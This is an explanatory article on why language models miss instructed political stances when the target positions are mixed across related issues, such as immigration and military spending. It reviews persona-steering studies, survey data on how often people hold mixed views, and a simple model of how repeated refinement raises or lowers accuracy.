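# Why language models give inconsistent value judgements when target positions conflict across related questions

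## What a conflict between target positions is

People can tell a language model which side to take on a contested political question. That side is the target position, and two target positions conflict when one is left-wing and the other, on a related question, is right-wing. Models follow such instructions fairly well when they concern a single issue, or when several of them all lean the same way politically. They do less well when the target positions conflict. A model may then take the requested side on one issue but not on the other, which makes its value judgements look inconsistent.

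A *stance* is the side an answer takes on a contested question. A *target position* is the stance that someone has instructed or trained a model to take on one issue. The model's *default position*, or prior, is the stance it takes when it has no target. *Steering* means moving the model's stance through written instructions, further training or direct changes to its activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output). A set of target positions is a *matched target* if they all lie on one political side and a *mixed target* if they fall on both.

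Take immigration and military spending. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, drew opposing stances on both subjects from a survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. On immigration, the left position favours a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants and the right position puts border security and enforcement first. On defence, the left position wants a much smaller military and the right position a much larger one. With spending standing in for size, that gives four possible instructions:

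- **Left on both (matched):** "Answer as a person who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants and much lower military spending."
- **Right on both (matched):** "Answer as a person who puts border enforcement first in immigration policy and wants much higher military spending."
- **Left on immigration, right on the military (mixed):** "Answer as a person who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants and much higher military spending."
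- **Right on immigration, left on the military (mixed):** "Answer as a person who puts border enforcement first in immigration policy and wants much lower military spending."

All four are equally explicit, and the mixed ones are no harder to parse. A position counts as "left" or "right" only because of who tends to hold it. Liu and colleagues ranked survey questions by the gap between liberals' and conservatives' answers and kept those with large gaps, leaving out any stance that more than 75% or fewer than 25% of respondents shared. The labels therefore describe only how American survey respondents answered, and someone could still argue that a large army is "really" a left-wing cause.

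Their own experiments used something similar to a mixed target, the *incongruous persona*, which is a character with one trait that makes its other traits less likely in survey data. An example is a political liberal who wants more military spending. One part of that persona is a group label, whereas both parts of a mixed target are stances. This matters when reading their results because "liberal" suggests views on dozens of issues, while "wants a path to citizenship" commits the speaker to just one.

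### Contradictions, unusual pairs and missed targets

"Inconsistent" can mean that two answers cannot both be right. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, gave the example of a person who wants higher government spending, lower government revenue and a budget closer to balance, all at once. A model that answers yes to a question and no to a paraphrase of it is inconsistent in the same way. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested largely for this kind of inconsistency by measuring how similar a model's answers stay across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations.

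Even within one topic, different answers need not contradict each other. Moore and colleagues expected less agreement between related questions than between paraphrases, because a person might oppose euthanasia morally without opposing it legally. Such positions are compatible, whether or not people often hold them together. Converse gives the example of the Shakers, an American religious sect that practised celibacy, plain dress and withdrawal from the secular world. They also prized technology and built a prototype of the washing machine. This would have surprised a visitor who knew the Amish and expected a similar dislike of machines, but it did not logically conflict with the Shakers' other practices.

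A missed target, by contrast, is a mismatch between an answer and an instruction. Suppose a model is instructed to go left on immigration and right on the military, but it argues for citizenship and for defence cuts. Those two answers are compatible, and many people hold both, but the model has failed to follow the instruction on the military. Had it argued for citizenship and a bigger defence budget, it would have succeeded, even though that pair of views is less common. Moore and colleagues' measures compare a model's answers with one another, so they would not detect this failure. From here on, "inconsistency" refers to missed targets.

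Mixed targets usually pair positions that are compatible but unusual to hold together. Someone can consistently want more soldiers and more citizens. Larger sets of targets can be incompatible, however. Lower taxes (right) and more generous welfare services (left) are compatible so long as the deficit may rise, and Converse reported that Americans who favoured expanding welfare tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes. But if a balanced budget is added as a third target, no answer can satisfy all three. Incompatibility can then explain why a model misses a target, which it cannot do in the immigration and military example.

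### Why some issues count as related

Immigration and military spending have little subject matter in common, but they count as related because opinions on them go together in surveys. Liberals and conservatives divide on both, so a person's answer on one helps somewhat in predicting their answer on the other. Converse, a political scientist, called this *constraint*. In its static sense, constraint is how successfully an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes could predict their others. For example, an American who opposes expanding Social Security, the public pension system, probably also opposes steeply progressive income taxes.

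Converse also defined constraint dynamically, as the probability that a change in one belief would psychologically require a compensating change in another. Language models have a rough counterpart, *spillover*, a change of stance on one issue caused by steering the model on another. For example, spillover occurs when an instruction to favour a bigger military also pushes the model's immigration answers to the right.

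Converse thought that constraint comes least from logic and most from social learning. A very small number of people work out whole belief systems, and everyone else receives them as packages. Most people learn which positions go together, but fewer learn why. The packages also change over time. By the 1960s the American temperance movement looked like a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important alliances with the urban left. Whether a given pair of positions is mixed therefore depends on the time and the country, and a set of targets written for one electorate may need new labels for another.

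How closely positions go together also depends on who holds them. Using data from 1958, Converse compared candidates for the US Congress with a cross-section of the electorate. He measured the association between positions with a coefficient that is zero when there is no association and one when the association is perfect.

| Average association, 1958 | Congressional candidates | General public |
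|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between issues and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Immigration was not among his issues, but pairing it with the military combines a domestic issue with a foreign policy one, and the figures are lowest for such pairs. Taking a left-wing position on one and a right-wing position on the other was hardly unusual among the general public in 1958, and a bit more unusual among politicians.

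Rapoport (1978) objected that correlations across an electorate measure the consistency of the electorate as a whole, and don't show how any one person formed their attitudes or whether one attitude depends on the other in that person's mind. Two issues can correlate because the same social groups happen to like both positions. The correlation is therefore enough to label targets as matched or mixed, but not to show that a person who holds a mixed pair feels any tension.

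More recent data also show a real but loose connection between positions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied which AI-written answers win approval from both sides of an issue, and also recorded their participants' own positions. The 20 issues included mass deportation and birthright citizenship, but none concerned defence. When the researchers coded each position as liberal or conservative, every correlation between issues was positive. The main dimension in the data ran from liberal to conservative. A second dimension accounted for almost as much of the variation, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty lined up more closely with it than with the first.

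Many people can hold mixed views even when positions on two issues are positively correlated. Suppose the public splits evenly on each of two yes-or-no issues, and the correlation between them is *r*. The share of people who answer yes on one issue and no on the other is then (1 − *r*)/2. That share is 40% at a correlation of 0.2 and still 25% at a correlation of 0.5.

### How many people hold mixed views

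Liu and colleagues used a Pew survey to list the ten beliefs most typical of self-described liberals in the United States and the ten most typical of self-described conservatives. They found that 44.5% of these people held at least one belief from the other group's list. This test is fairly easy to meet, since one belief out of ten is enough. If the ten beliefs were independent, a chance of about 6% on each would produce the same total. On the other hand, these are the ten beliefs that best separate the two groups, and the figure leaves out everyone who identifies with neither.

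For *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 10,357 US adults in November 2025 and sorted them into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions on values and policy, without using party affiliation. Four of the groups are strongly ideological, two on the left and two on the right. The other five, which make up about 62% of adults, hold more mixed values.

The largest group, at 18%, is what Pew calls the Order and Opportunity Left. Its members are economically liberal, yet 74% think it is extremely or very important for the United States to maintain secure borders, compared with 20% of the most progressive group. Most of them also support a path to legal status for immigrants living in the country illegally. This combination shows how much the running example simplifies, since citizenship and border security are opposites only when a question forces people to say which should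 come first.

On the military half of the example, Pew Research Center's *The political typology and foreign policy* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans think it at least somewhat important for their country to be the world's only military superpower. The right-leaning groups make up 44% of the public, and a disengaged middle group makes up 9%. Even if everyone in these groups agreed, roughly 18 of the 71 points would have to come from groups left of centre. Wanting superpower status is not quite the same as wanting a bigger defence budget, so this is only indirect evidence that many people hold the left-right combination.

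The study by Stray and colleagues gives the most direct count of mixed positions on concrete policies. Each of 7,434 participants reported a position on four issues drawn at random from the 20, and a majority took the liberal side on some and the conservative side on others. The participants came from an online recruitment platform with quotas of 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals, so they are not a random sample of Americans. But because only 15% were moderates, the majority with mixed positions must include many people who call themselves liberal or conservative.

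### Per-issue and joint accuracy

For a mixed target, *per-issue accuracy* is the share of single answers that match their target, and *joint accuracy* is the share of cases in which every answer in a set does. If a model matches its target 90% of the time on immigration and on military spending, and its errors on the two issues are independent, it matches both in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. With four such issues, the figure falls to about 66%.

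The assumption that misses are independent may well be wrong. Joint accuracy stays at 90% if the misses always occur together and drops to 80% if they never do. Averages can be even less informative when the two issues differ in difficulty. A model that reaches its immigration target every time and its military target 80% of the time has the same 90% per-issue average as the first model, but all its failures are on the military issue.

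A joint score can be low even when two targets don't conflict, because multiplication alone lowers it. A better test of conflict is to compare matched and mixed targets using the same issues, the same number of answers and the same kind of score. Models' default positions also need checking, because they often lean left. Where they do, a model may hit the left-left target without changing its answers.

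Liu and colleagues' "steerability score" is a per-issue measure. They had models write statements in the voice of a persona, had GPT-4 judge which of two opposing stances each statement supported, and calculated the share that matched the persona's assigned stance. Some systems also get more than one attempt, through *refinement rounds* in which a model's answer, or the instruction behind it, is checked and revised. Both kinds of accuracy can be recorded after each round.

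### Who needs mixed targets

Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents have the clearest need for mixed sets of positions. Stray and colleagues suggest using synthetic respondents, validated against their human data, to score new AI answers without running a new survey each time. Such a respondent could start from a group label ("answer like a Democrat"), but several studies that Moore and colleagues cite found that a person's earlier survey answers predict later ones better than any group label does. Real people hold mixed sets of positions, so a simulation built on their earlier answers will contain them too. If the model then changes unusual answers to match the rest, the simulated public will be more neatly divided than the real one. Liu and colleagues worry that such simulations would reinforce stereotypes about what each group believes and could feed polarisation.

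An assistant adapted to one person's views has the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, a user might want a path to citizenship and a larger army, and ask for help with a letter to a member of Congress about the defence budget. An assistant that has recorded the user's view on immigration and infers the rest from it will draft a letter that misrepresents the user's view on defence.

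## How much harder mixed targets are to reach

Liu and colleagues were the first to measure the gap clearly. Newer models have long replaced the seven they tested, but their design is better than most later work at separating the effect of conflict from other reasons for missing a target.

Liu and colleagues took 20 political stances from the Pew data, in ten opposing pairs, and wrote three kinds of persona for each stance. The base persona had only the stance, such as wanting a much larger military. The congruous persona added the label of the group that holds the stance more often, which in this example is political conservatives, and the incongruous persona added the opposite label. They left out stances that fewer than 5% of a group held, so the incongruous personas describe reasonably common kinds of people.

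Each model wrote 50 statements for every wording of a persona, with the label before the stance in some prompts and after it in others. GPT-4 judged the statements and had to pick one of the two opposing stances for each, so statements unrelated to the issue would score around 50%.

| Model | Stance alone | Congruous label | Incongruous label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.5% |
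| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 95.1% | 94.1% | 78.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 92.0% | 93.4% | 78.7% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 89.7% | 90.6% | 81.5% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 92.4% | 93.5% | 69.5% |
| Tulu 2 SFT 70B | 85.7% | 86.3% | 75.6% |
| Tulu 2 SFT 7B | 86.2% | 90.0% | 63.8% |
| Average | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |

The Tulu 2 models start from the same base as Llama 2 Chat but differ in their final training. The SFT versions learned to imitate example answers, and the DPO versions also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers.

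On average, models missed 7.5% of targets with a congruous label and 24.1%, more than three times as many, with an incongruous one. Base personas, which gave the stance alone, missed 8.4%, so congruous labels helped very little and nearly the whole gap comes from incongruous labels making targets harder to reach. GPT-3.5-Turbo shows this most clearly. It hit every political target when given the stance alone, so it could clearly write in favour of those stances, but it missed about one in six when the label conflicted. The task was also easy, since a model could pass by restating its stance in other words.

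The loss ranged from 9 points for the larger Tulu 2 DPO model to 26 for the smaller SFT model. In the Tulu family, the 7B models lost more than twice as much as the 70B models, but the two Llama 2 Chat models both lost about 15 points despite a tenfold difference in size. The effect was also widespread across stances. Of the 140 combinations of model and political stance, 101 showed a statistically significant difference between the two labels, and another 16 differed by at least 5 points, but not significantly.

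Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 20 stances about race, using the labels "black" and "white", and 20 about gender, using "male" and "female". The average fell from 89.1% to 81.2% for race and from 82.8% to 78.1% for gender. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost only about a point on race and nothing on gender. These smaller losses fit a pattern across stances, in which an incongruous label caused a larger loss when the two groups disagreed more about the stance in the survey. This disagreement accounted for about a third of the variation in the size of the loss. The paper's headline figure of 9.7 points averages over politics, race and gender, so it understates the political effect of 16.6 points.

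### What the persona test leaves out

GPT-4 scored only the stance of each statement. Nobody checked whether the statement also fit the group label, for example whether an argument for a larger military still sounded like a liberal's. The 75.9% is therefore per-issue accuracy on the stance, which is the unusual half of the persona. Accuracy on stance and group label together could be lower.

The stance-alone scores do supply a benchmark for the immigration and military example. Averaged over the two Llama 2 Chat models, 92.2% of statements hit the target for a path to citizenship, 79.8% for border enforcement, 96.0% for a much larger military and 94.2% for a much smaller one. If the models could combine these stances without any interference, and missed each one independently, joint accuracy would be:

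- **Left on both:** 0.922 × 0.942 = 86.9%
- **Right on both:** 0.798 × 0.960 = 76.6%
- **Left on immigration, right on the military:** 0.922 × 0.960 = 88.5%
- **Right on immigration, left on the military:** 0.798 × 0.942 = 75.2%

The matched and mixed pairs both average about 82%, so single-issue difficulty alone would produce no average gap between them, although individual pairs would differ widely. A study that compared only "left on both" with "right on immigration, left on the military" would find a gap of nearly 12 points even if conflict between targets had no effect. Liu and colleagues never gave a model two stances at once, so there is no observed figure to compare with this benchmark.

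### Seven commercial models in 2026

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. It used a 70-item political questionnaire that scores respondents from 0 to 100 on each of four axes. These cover the economy (market versus left), society (tradition versus progress), government (authority versus liberty) and foreign relations.

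The researchers steered each model with a paragraph-long persona in its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. The 12 personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three levels of intensity. The researchers also ran a baseline without a persona. Each of the seven models answered each of the 70 items ten times in all 13 conditions, giving 63,700 answers.

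Recent models are easy to steer, judging by how much more the persona mattered than the choice of model. Persona accounted for about 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, while differences between models accounted for less than 3% on either.

On a chart of economics against society, the answers clustered along a diagonal from Left-Progressive to Right-Traditional, and few fell in the Left-Traditional and Right-Progressive quadrants. Each persona named only one axis, so movement on the other axis is spillover. A persona that pushed economic answers left also tended to make social answers more progressive. Under the most radical economic-left persona, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview gave somewhat less left-wing economic answers than under the milder version, while their social answers became still more progressive.

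None of the 12 personas called for the combinations in the sparse quadrants, so sparseness alone doesn't show that the models can't reach them. Bućan and colleagues therefore ran two follow-up pilots with personas that specified a position on both axes.

### The pilots with two axes at once

The first pilot paired economics with government and the second paired economics with society. Each had four new personas of the highest intensity, one for each corner of the map. In the second pilot, a "Faithful Distributist" represented the Left-Traditional corner and an "Open-Market Modernist" represented the Right-Progressive one. All seven models answered the 70 items five times under each persona and five times without one, which gave 12,250 answers per pilot.

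Bućan and colleagues then measured how far each model's average position was from the corner it was supposed to reach. The table shows the mean distance to the two matched corners and to the two mixed ones, in points on the 0–100 scales. A model at the centre of the map would be 70.7 points from every corner.

| Model | Government: matched | Government: mixed | Society: matched | Society: mixed |
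|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 28.1 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 36.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 24.3 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5 | 31.1 | 33.7 | 31.9 | 44.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.7 | 39.1 | 31.7 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8 | 49.4 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 43.1 | 48.8 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 44.5 | 48.8 | 43.7 | 49.5 |

On economics and society, all seven models ended closer to the matched corners than to the mixed ones, by 5.8 to 12.9 points and 9.9 on average. On economics and government, six of the seven did, by 2.7 to 11.4 points, while Grok 4.3 ended marginally closer to the mixed corners. The average gap across all seven was 5.4 points.

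The government pairing may show a smaller gap because it is a weaker test of mixing. Bućan and colleagues count right-wing economics with personal liberty as an off-diagonal combination, but free markets and suspicion of the state have long gone together on the American right. Right-wing economics with progressive social views is a less familiar combination.

The differences between models were larger than the gap between matched and mixed targets. Qwen3.6 Max Preview and Grok 4.3 came closer to the mixed corners than Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came to the matched ones. Those last three moved so little under any persona that each model's four average positions enclosed only 10–15% of the map, compared with 23–39% for the other four models. On economics and government, the average positions of each of those other four models were in the requested quadrants for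 mixed personas as well as matched ones, but they didn't go as far toward the mixed corners.

The first pilot also showed spillover. Its personas contained no views on society, yet each model's society score varied by 32 to 62 points across them. All seven models scored on the tradition side of the midpoint with the authoritarian-right persona and on the progress side with the other three. Neither right-wing economics nor authoritarian government was enough on its own to move the social answers across the midpoint, but the two together were. Models may treat that combination as a familiar right-wing position that includes traditional social views, or their default social answers may be progressive enough that it takes both to move them across.

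### How much weight the pilots can bear

The statistical evidence is about as strong as seven models allow. The second pilot's p-value of 0.008 is the lowest possible for seven gaps in the researchers' test, and the first pilot's is 0.016. However, the models aren't fully independent, so seven gaps in the same direction are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. In the main study, the most intense personas moved the same items in much the same way in all seven models, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.81 between pairs of models.

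The questionnaire is a bigger problem because many items count towards more than one axis, so an answer that raises the economic score can also shift the society score. A respondent who played a Left-Traditional character perfectly might still be unable to reach that corner. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell this apart from resistance by the models using their pilots. The item weights are public, so someone could calculate how close it is possible to get to each corner, but the paper doesn't report that calculation.

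A model's starting point also creates a small gap between matched and mixed targets. Suppose a model starts at 60 on economics and 70 on society, inside the Left-Progressive quadrant, and every persona moves it exactly halfway to the intended corner. It will finish an average of 1.4 points closer to the matched corners than to the mixed ones, even though it followed all four personas equally well. If it starts at 70 and 80, the difference grows to 4.0 points. All the models except Grok 4.3 started in that quadrant, so their starting points may account for part of the measured gap, though probably not most of the 9.9 points on economics and society.

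Bućan and colleagues also used a single wording for each two-axis persona. If the wording of "Faithful Distributist" were awkward, the results would look the same as if the model struggled with mixed targets.

### Authoritarian-left and libertarian-right personas

The pilots average the two mixed corners together, which could hide a difference between them. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, report the two corners separately. They gave eight open-weight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models a persona for each quadrant of the Political Compass, an online test with 62 propositions, an economic axis and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. For each persona, they sampled 300 combinations of wording, answer format and language (14 languages) and ran them at three levels of numerical precision. This handles the single-wording problem much better than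 the pilots do.

They also scored each axis separately, as the share of items on which the model's most probable answer pointed towards the target. Every item has two answers on each side, so a model that ignored the content would score 50%. The smallest Gemma model did exactly that under every persona. These are the averages for the other seven, worked out from the results for each model:

| Persona | Economic answers on target | Social answers on target |
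|---|---|---|
| Libertarian-left (matched) | 70% | 79% |
| Authoritarian-right (matched) | 62% | 67% |
| Libertarian-right (mixed) | 68% | 63% |
| Authoritarian-left (mixed) | 74% | 48% |

The authoritarian-left persona shifted economic answers in its intended direction more reliably than any other persona did, but its social answers split almost evenly. Debevc and colleagues identify this as the clearest failure in their data. The libertarian-right persona seems successful by comparison, since all seven models scored above chance on both axes. On that reading, the difficulty is specific to one mixture rather than common to all mixed targets.

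Besides chance, the mixed personas can be compared with the models' default answers. Without any persona, the same seven models gave libertarian answers to 63% of the social items. The libertarian-right persona left that figure unchanged on average, and no single model moved by more than three points. The libertarian-left persona raised it to 79%. Pairing a libertarian target with right-wing instead of left-wing economics therefore lowered the score on the social axis by 16 points, and pairing an authoritarian target with left-wing instead of right-wing economics lowered it by 19 (from 67% to 48%). The two mixed personas look so different mainly because the models lean libertarian on social items by default.

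Economic answers, by contrast, were on target slightly more often for the mixed personas, by five or six points on average. The wording of the personas could explain this. The paper mentions a Marxist persona and a laissez-faire one, which presumably belong to the authoritarian-left and libertarian-right quadrants. Both labels indicate much more about economic views than about views on social order. A model that treats them as economic identities would do well on the economic items but have little information for answering the rest.

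Longer personas, which set out economic and social principles in several sentences, pushed the larger models further towards the economic extremes. They made no difference to models below 8B.

Refusals don't explain the authoritarian-left result. In a separate English-language test where models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, a search found refusal phrases in 0.04% of the social answers under that persona. Some of the written answers suggest a problem with the scoring instead. One Gemma model, playing the authoritarian leftist, rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. An authoritarian socialist could reasonably say this, but the test counts it as libertarian. Such scoring may account for part of the 19-point loss, but Debevc and colleagues say they can't tell from their experiment how much.

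### Users with crossed values

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of task and found no visible penalty for mixed targets. It tested reward models, which judge answers instead of writing them and which developers use to train other models. Each reward model received a user's profile and had to pick which of two answers that user would prefer.

The profiles came from the World Values Survey, an international survey programme. The researchers sorted respondents along two dimensions, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which prioritise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which prioritise quality of life. Of about 94,000 respondents, 41% had traditional and survival values, and 29% had secular and self-expression values. The remaining 30% had one of the two crossed combinations, traditional with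 self-expression or secular with survival. That share would be about 49% if the dimensions were unrelated, so crossed values are common but rarer than chance would predict, much like mixed pairs of political positions.

The six judges did 1–2% better for both secular groups, one crossed and one not, than for the traditional groups. Secular users with survival values therefore got slightly better results than traditional users with survival values, the largest and most typical group. Any general penalty for crossing was too small to show up against this tilt towards secular users.

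The task helps explain the result. A profile contained about 200 statements of the user's values, and each question depended on one of them. Judges were over 99% accurate when Ghate and colleagues gave them only the relevant parts of the profile, but the best reached only about 75% with the full profile, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the right statement. A judge that finds it doesn't have to infer anything from the rest of the profile or write an answer in the voice of an unusual person. A third of the comparisons also depended on style rather than values, which may have diluted any difference between the groups. The result still suggests that a mixed profile does little harm when the user's view on the issue is in the prompt and the model only has to recognise an answer that fits it.

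### Matched targets that models also miss

A gap between mixed and matched targets is only meaningful if models reach the matched ones, and small models often don't. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models the Political Compass test, using synthetic personas with explicit political cues added. The cues covered only the two matched corners, right-authoritarian and left-libertarian. Right-authoritarian cues moved every model in the intended direction. Left-libertarian cues moved all the models above 70 billion parameters as intended, but they moved three of the four models with 7–8 billion parameters to the right on economics.

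Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, also steered models only towards all-left or all-right targets. They put political labels or lists of stances in the system prompt, or answers to other political questions in the user's message, and then asked the models yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Most models moved mainly along one of these two axes, and which one depended on the steering method. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano moved along both.

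Many of the models that Bianchi and colleagues tested did not move along a diagonal, because a consistent set of left-wing cues was too weak to shift both kinds of answer. When the researchers reversed the sense of the questions, most of them also moved in the opposite direction to the one intended, so some of the measured movement may have little to do with politics. A mixed-target experiment on such models would record many misses, and without a matched comparison, researchers could easily blame those misses on conflict between the targets.

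### The gap in recent models

The best available figures for the commercial models of 2025 and 2026 come from the pilots by Bućan and colleagues, which found 5 and 10 points of extra distance for mixed targets. The models ended about 15% further from mixed corners than from matched ones on economics and government, and 28% further on economics and society. For the open-weight models that Debevc and colleagues tested, the gap was about 17 percentage points on the social axis and slightly negative on the economic one, or roughly 6 points if both axes count equally. None of these figures can be converted into the 16.6 points that Liu and colleagues measured, which came from short statements about a single stance, so we cannot tell whether the gap has shrunk since 2024.

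Better steering in general doesn't seem to remove the extra difficulty of mixed targets. In the data from Debevc and colleagues, the loss on social questions from a mixed persona was 5–7 points for the two 4B models and 21–29 points for the largest Gemma and Qwen models. The small models hardly followed any persona, so a mixed one could not lower their results much. Similarly, in the second pilot, the four models that moved furthest had an average gap of 11.3 points on economics and society, compared with 8.1 for the three that moved least. The Tulu models showed the opposite pattern in 2024, with a much smaller loss at 70B than at 7B, but even the small ones followed their matched personas at least 90% of the time.

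The recent tests are also harder than the instructions most users would give. In them, a model plays an extreme character and answers dozens of questions, many on subjects that the persona doesn't mention. An instruction to favour a path to citizenship and a bigger defence budget names both positions, and a current model may well follow it almost every time. None of these studies tested that case or reported joint accuracy on two named issues.

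## What happens to accuracy over repeated refinement

Most of the tests so far scored a model's first answer. A system that checks its answers and tries again might do better, because a missed target is often easy to spot. If a user wants a letter in favour of a bigger defence budget and the draft argues for cuts, a check should catch the mistake. But a revision can make a correct answer wrong, so extra rounds can also lower accuracy.

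For a mixed target such as left on immigration and right on the military, a refinement loop works like this:

1. The model answers a question on each issue, or writes one text that covers both.
2. A checker compares the stance on each issue with its target position. The checker may be the same model, another model or a person.
3. The checker writes feedback, such as "The immigration part is right, but the defence part argues for cuts."
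4. The model revises its work, with the earlier version and the feedback in its prompt.
5. The loop returns to step 2 until both stances pass or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

No published experiment appears to have run such a loop on matched and mixed targets and reported accuracy after each round. The idea that accuracy on mixed targets falls over rounds therefore rests on indirect evidence, much of it from mathematics, coding and exam questions.

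*VALUEFLOW* (2026), the closest work on conflicting targets, steered models towards several values at once, each with an intensity from strongly negative to strongly positive. When two values were opposed, models tended to favour one over the other. In a test with five values, a strong push towards universalism could lower conformity even when the instruction was to increase it. This shows that targets can interfere with each other, but not whether the interference grows or shrinks over rounds of refinement.

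### Revising the answer or the description behind it

Correcting one letter about defence leaves the next letter just as likely to go wrong. Rewriting the instruction or value description used to produce the letters changes every later answer, so it can fix or damage many at once. For example, a rewrite might add that the user's views on defence cannot be inferred from their views on immigration.

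To reach *reflective equilibrium*, a person revises their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two no longer conflict. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) traces the idea to Rawls's work of 1971. A refinement loop needs a different test when the target positions conflict across related questions, because a checker that looks for coherence might treat an unusual pair of positions as an error and correct it.

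Written descriptions seem to improve for a few rounds of revision and then stop improving. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), a model predicted people's clicks from a written description of what makes people click. Revising the description raised accuracy from 66.8% to 74.7% on 1,000 held-out records, with negligible changes after the fourth iteration. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) also reports that models trained on refined instructions made most of their gains in the early iterations.

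Further rounds of refinement can make a description less concise without making it more accurate. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models proposed counterexamples to a definition and then repaired it, for up to 50 iterations. Accuracy scores from a model judge rose modestly in the first two iterations and then levelled off, while conciseness scores fell steadily from 4.9 to 1.7. When different models took part in a chain, only 21% of the counterexamples were valid, so the models made most of their repairs in response to invalid objections.

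Accuracy also depends on whether a new description replaces the old one or is added after it. In *CLASH* (2025), models read about characters whose values had changed and answered questions about their earlier and current values. In one version of the test, Qwen2.5-72B answered 96% of questions about the earlier values correctly, but only 49% of those about the current ones. A loop that keeps appending corrections ("the user now wants more military spending") could have the same problem.

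### A model of repairs and breakages

A simple model shows how accuracy can rise or fall over rounds. Suppose that in each round a correct answer breaks with probability *b* and a wrong answer is fixed with probability *r*. (This *r* is a repair rate and has nothing to do with the correlation used earlier.) If accuracy is *a* before a round, then afterwards it is:

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Accuracy moves towards *r*/(*r* + *b*), wherever it started. Each round multiplies the distance to that value by 1 − *r* − *b*. The table starts from 80% accuracy and uses a repair rate of 0.30 in both columns.

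| Round | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 82% | 70% |
| 2 | 83% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 62.5% |
| Eventual level | 86% | 60% |

In both cases, refinement is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to make a right one wrong, yet accuracy falls in the second column. At 80% accuracy there are four right answers for every wrong one, so refinement helps only if it corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. The required ratio rises with initial accuracy, so refinement does harm more easily when the first answers are better.

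Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it on eight models and eight datasets covering mathematics, code, instruction-following and question answering. In each round, they asked the model the question again and showed it only its most recent answer. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results. When they artificially changed the initial accuracy, accuracy still ended up at the same level.

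If matched and mixed targets had the same repair and breakage rates, repeated refinement would close the gap between them. With *r* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.05, for example, the 16.6-point gap in the persona test by Liu, Diab and Fried would shrink to 10.8 points after one round and 4.6 after three. Part of this would come from the congruous personas getting worse, because they start above the 86% accuracy that both groups would eventually reach. The gap would last only if mixed targets had a higher breakage rate or a lower repair rate.

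### Why repairing one half might break the other

One hypothesis is that breakage is more common with mixed targets because a repair on one issue disturbs the other. Suppose a draft gets immigration right and defence wrong, and the model is told to make a stronger case for military spending. It rewrites the whole text in a more right-wing voice, which makes the immigration section less favourable to a path to citizenship. In the next round, the model is told to show more sympathy towards immigrants, and it weakens the case for military spending. With matched targets, this spillover would push the other answer towards its target, so it might even lower *b*.

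Joint accuracy, the share of cases where both answers are right, could be much lower if repairing one answer often breaks the other. Suppose a loop repairs 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones in each round, independently on each issue. Both answers would eventually be right in about 73% of cases. If each repair on one issue also had a 50% chance of breaking a right answer on the other, joint accuracy would settle at about 60%, and per-issue accuracy at 79% instead of 86%. These rates are invented, and no one has measured them for political stances.

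The risk also depends on what the loop revises. If the two answers come from separate prompts and the model revises only the wrong one, the right one doesn't change. The hypothesis applies when both stances are in the same text, conversation or value description.

### Refinement without outside feedback

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests of repeated revision. It gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 domains, including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 graded every response against the problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. A response passed only if it met every criterion, so the pass rate is a kind of joint accuracy.

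When models had to revise without feedback, their pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points from the first turn to the fifth. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, went from 29.5% to 31.3%, and GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%. Most models stopped revising after three or four turns, although most of their responses still failed.

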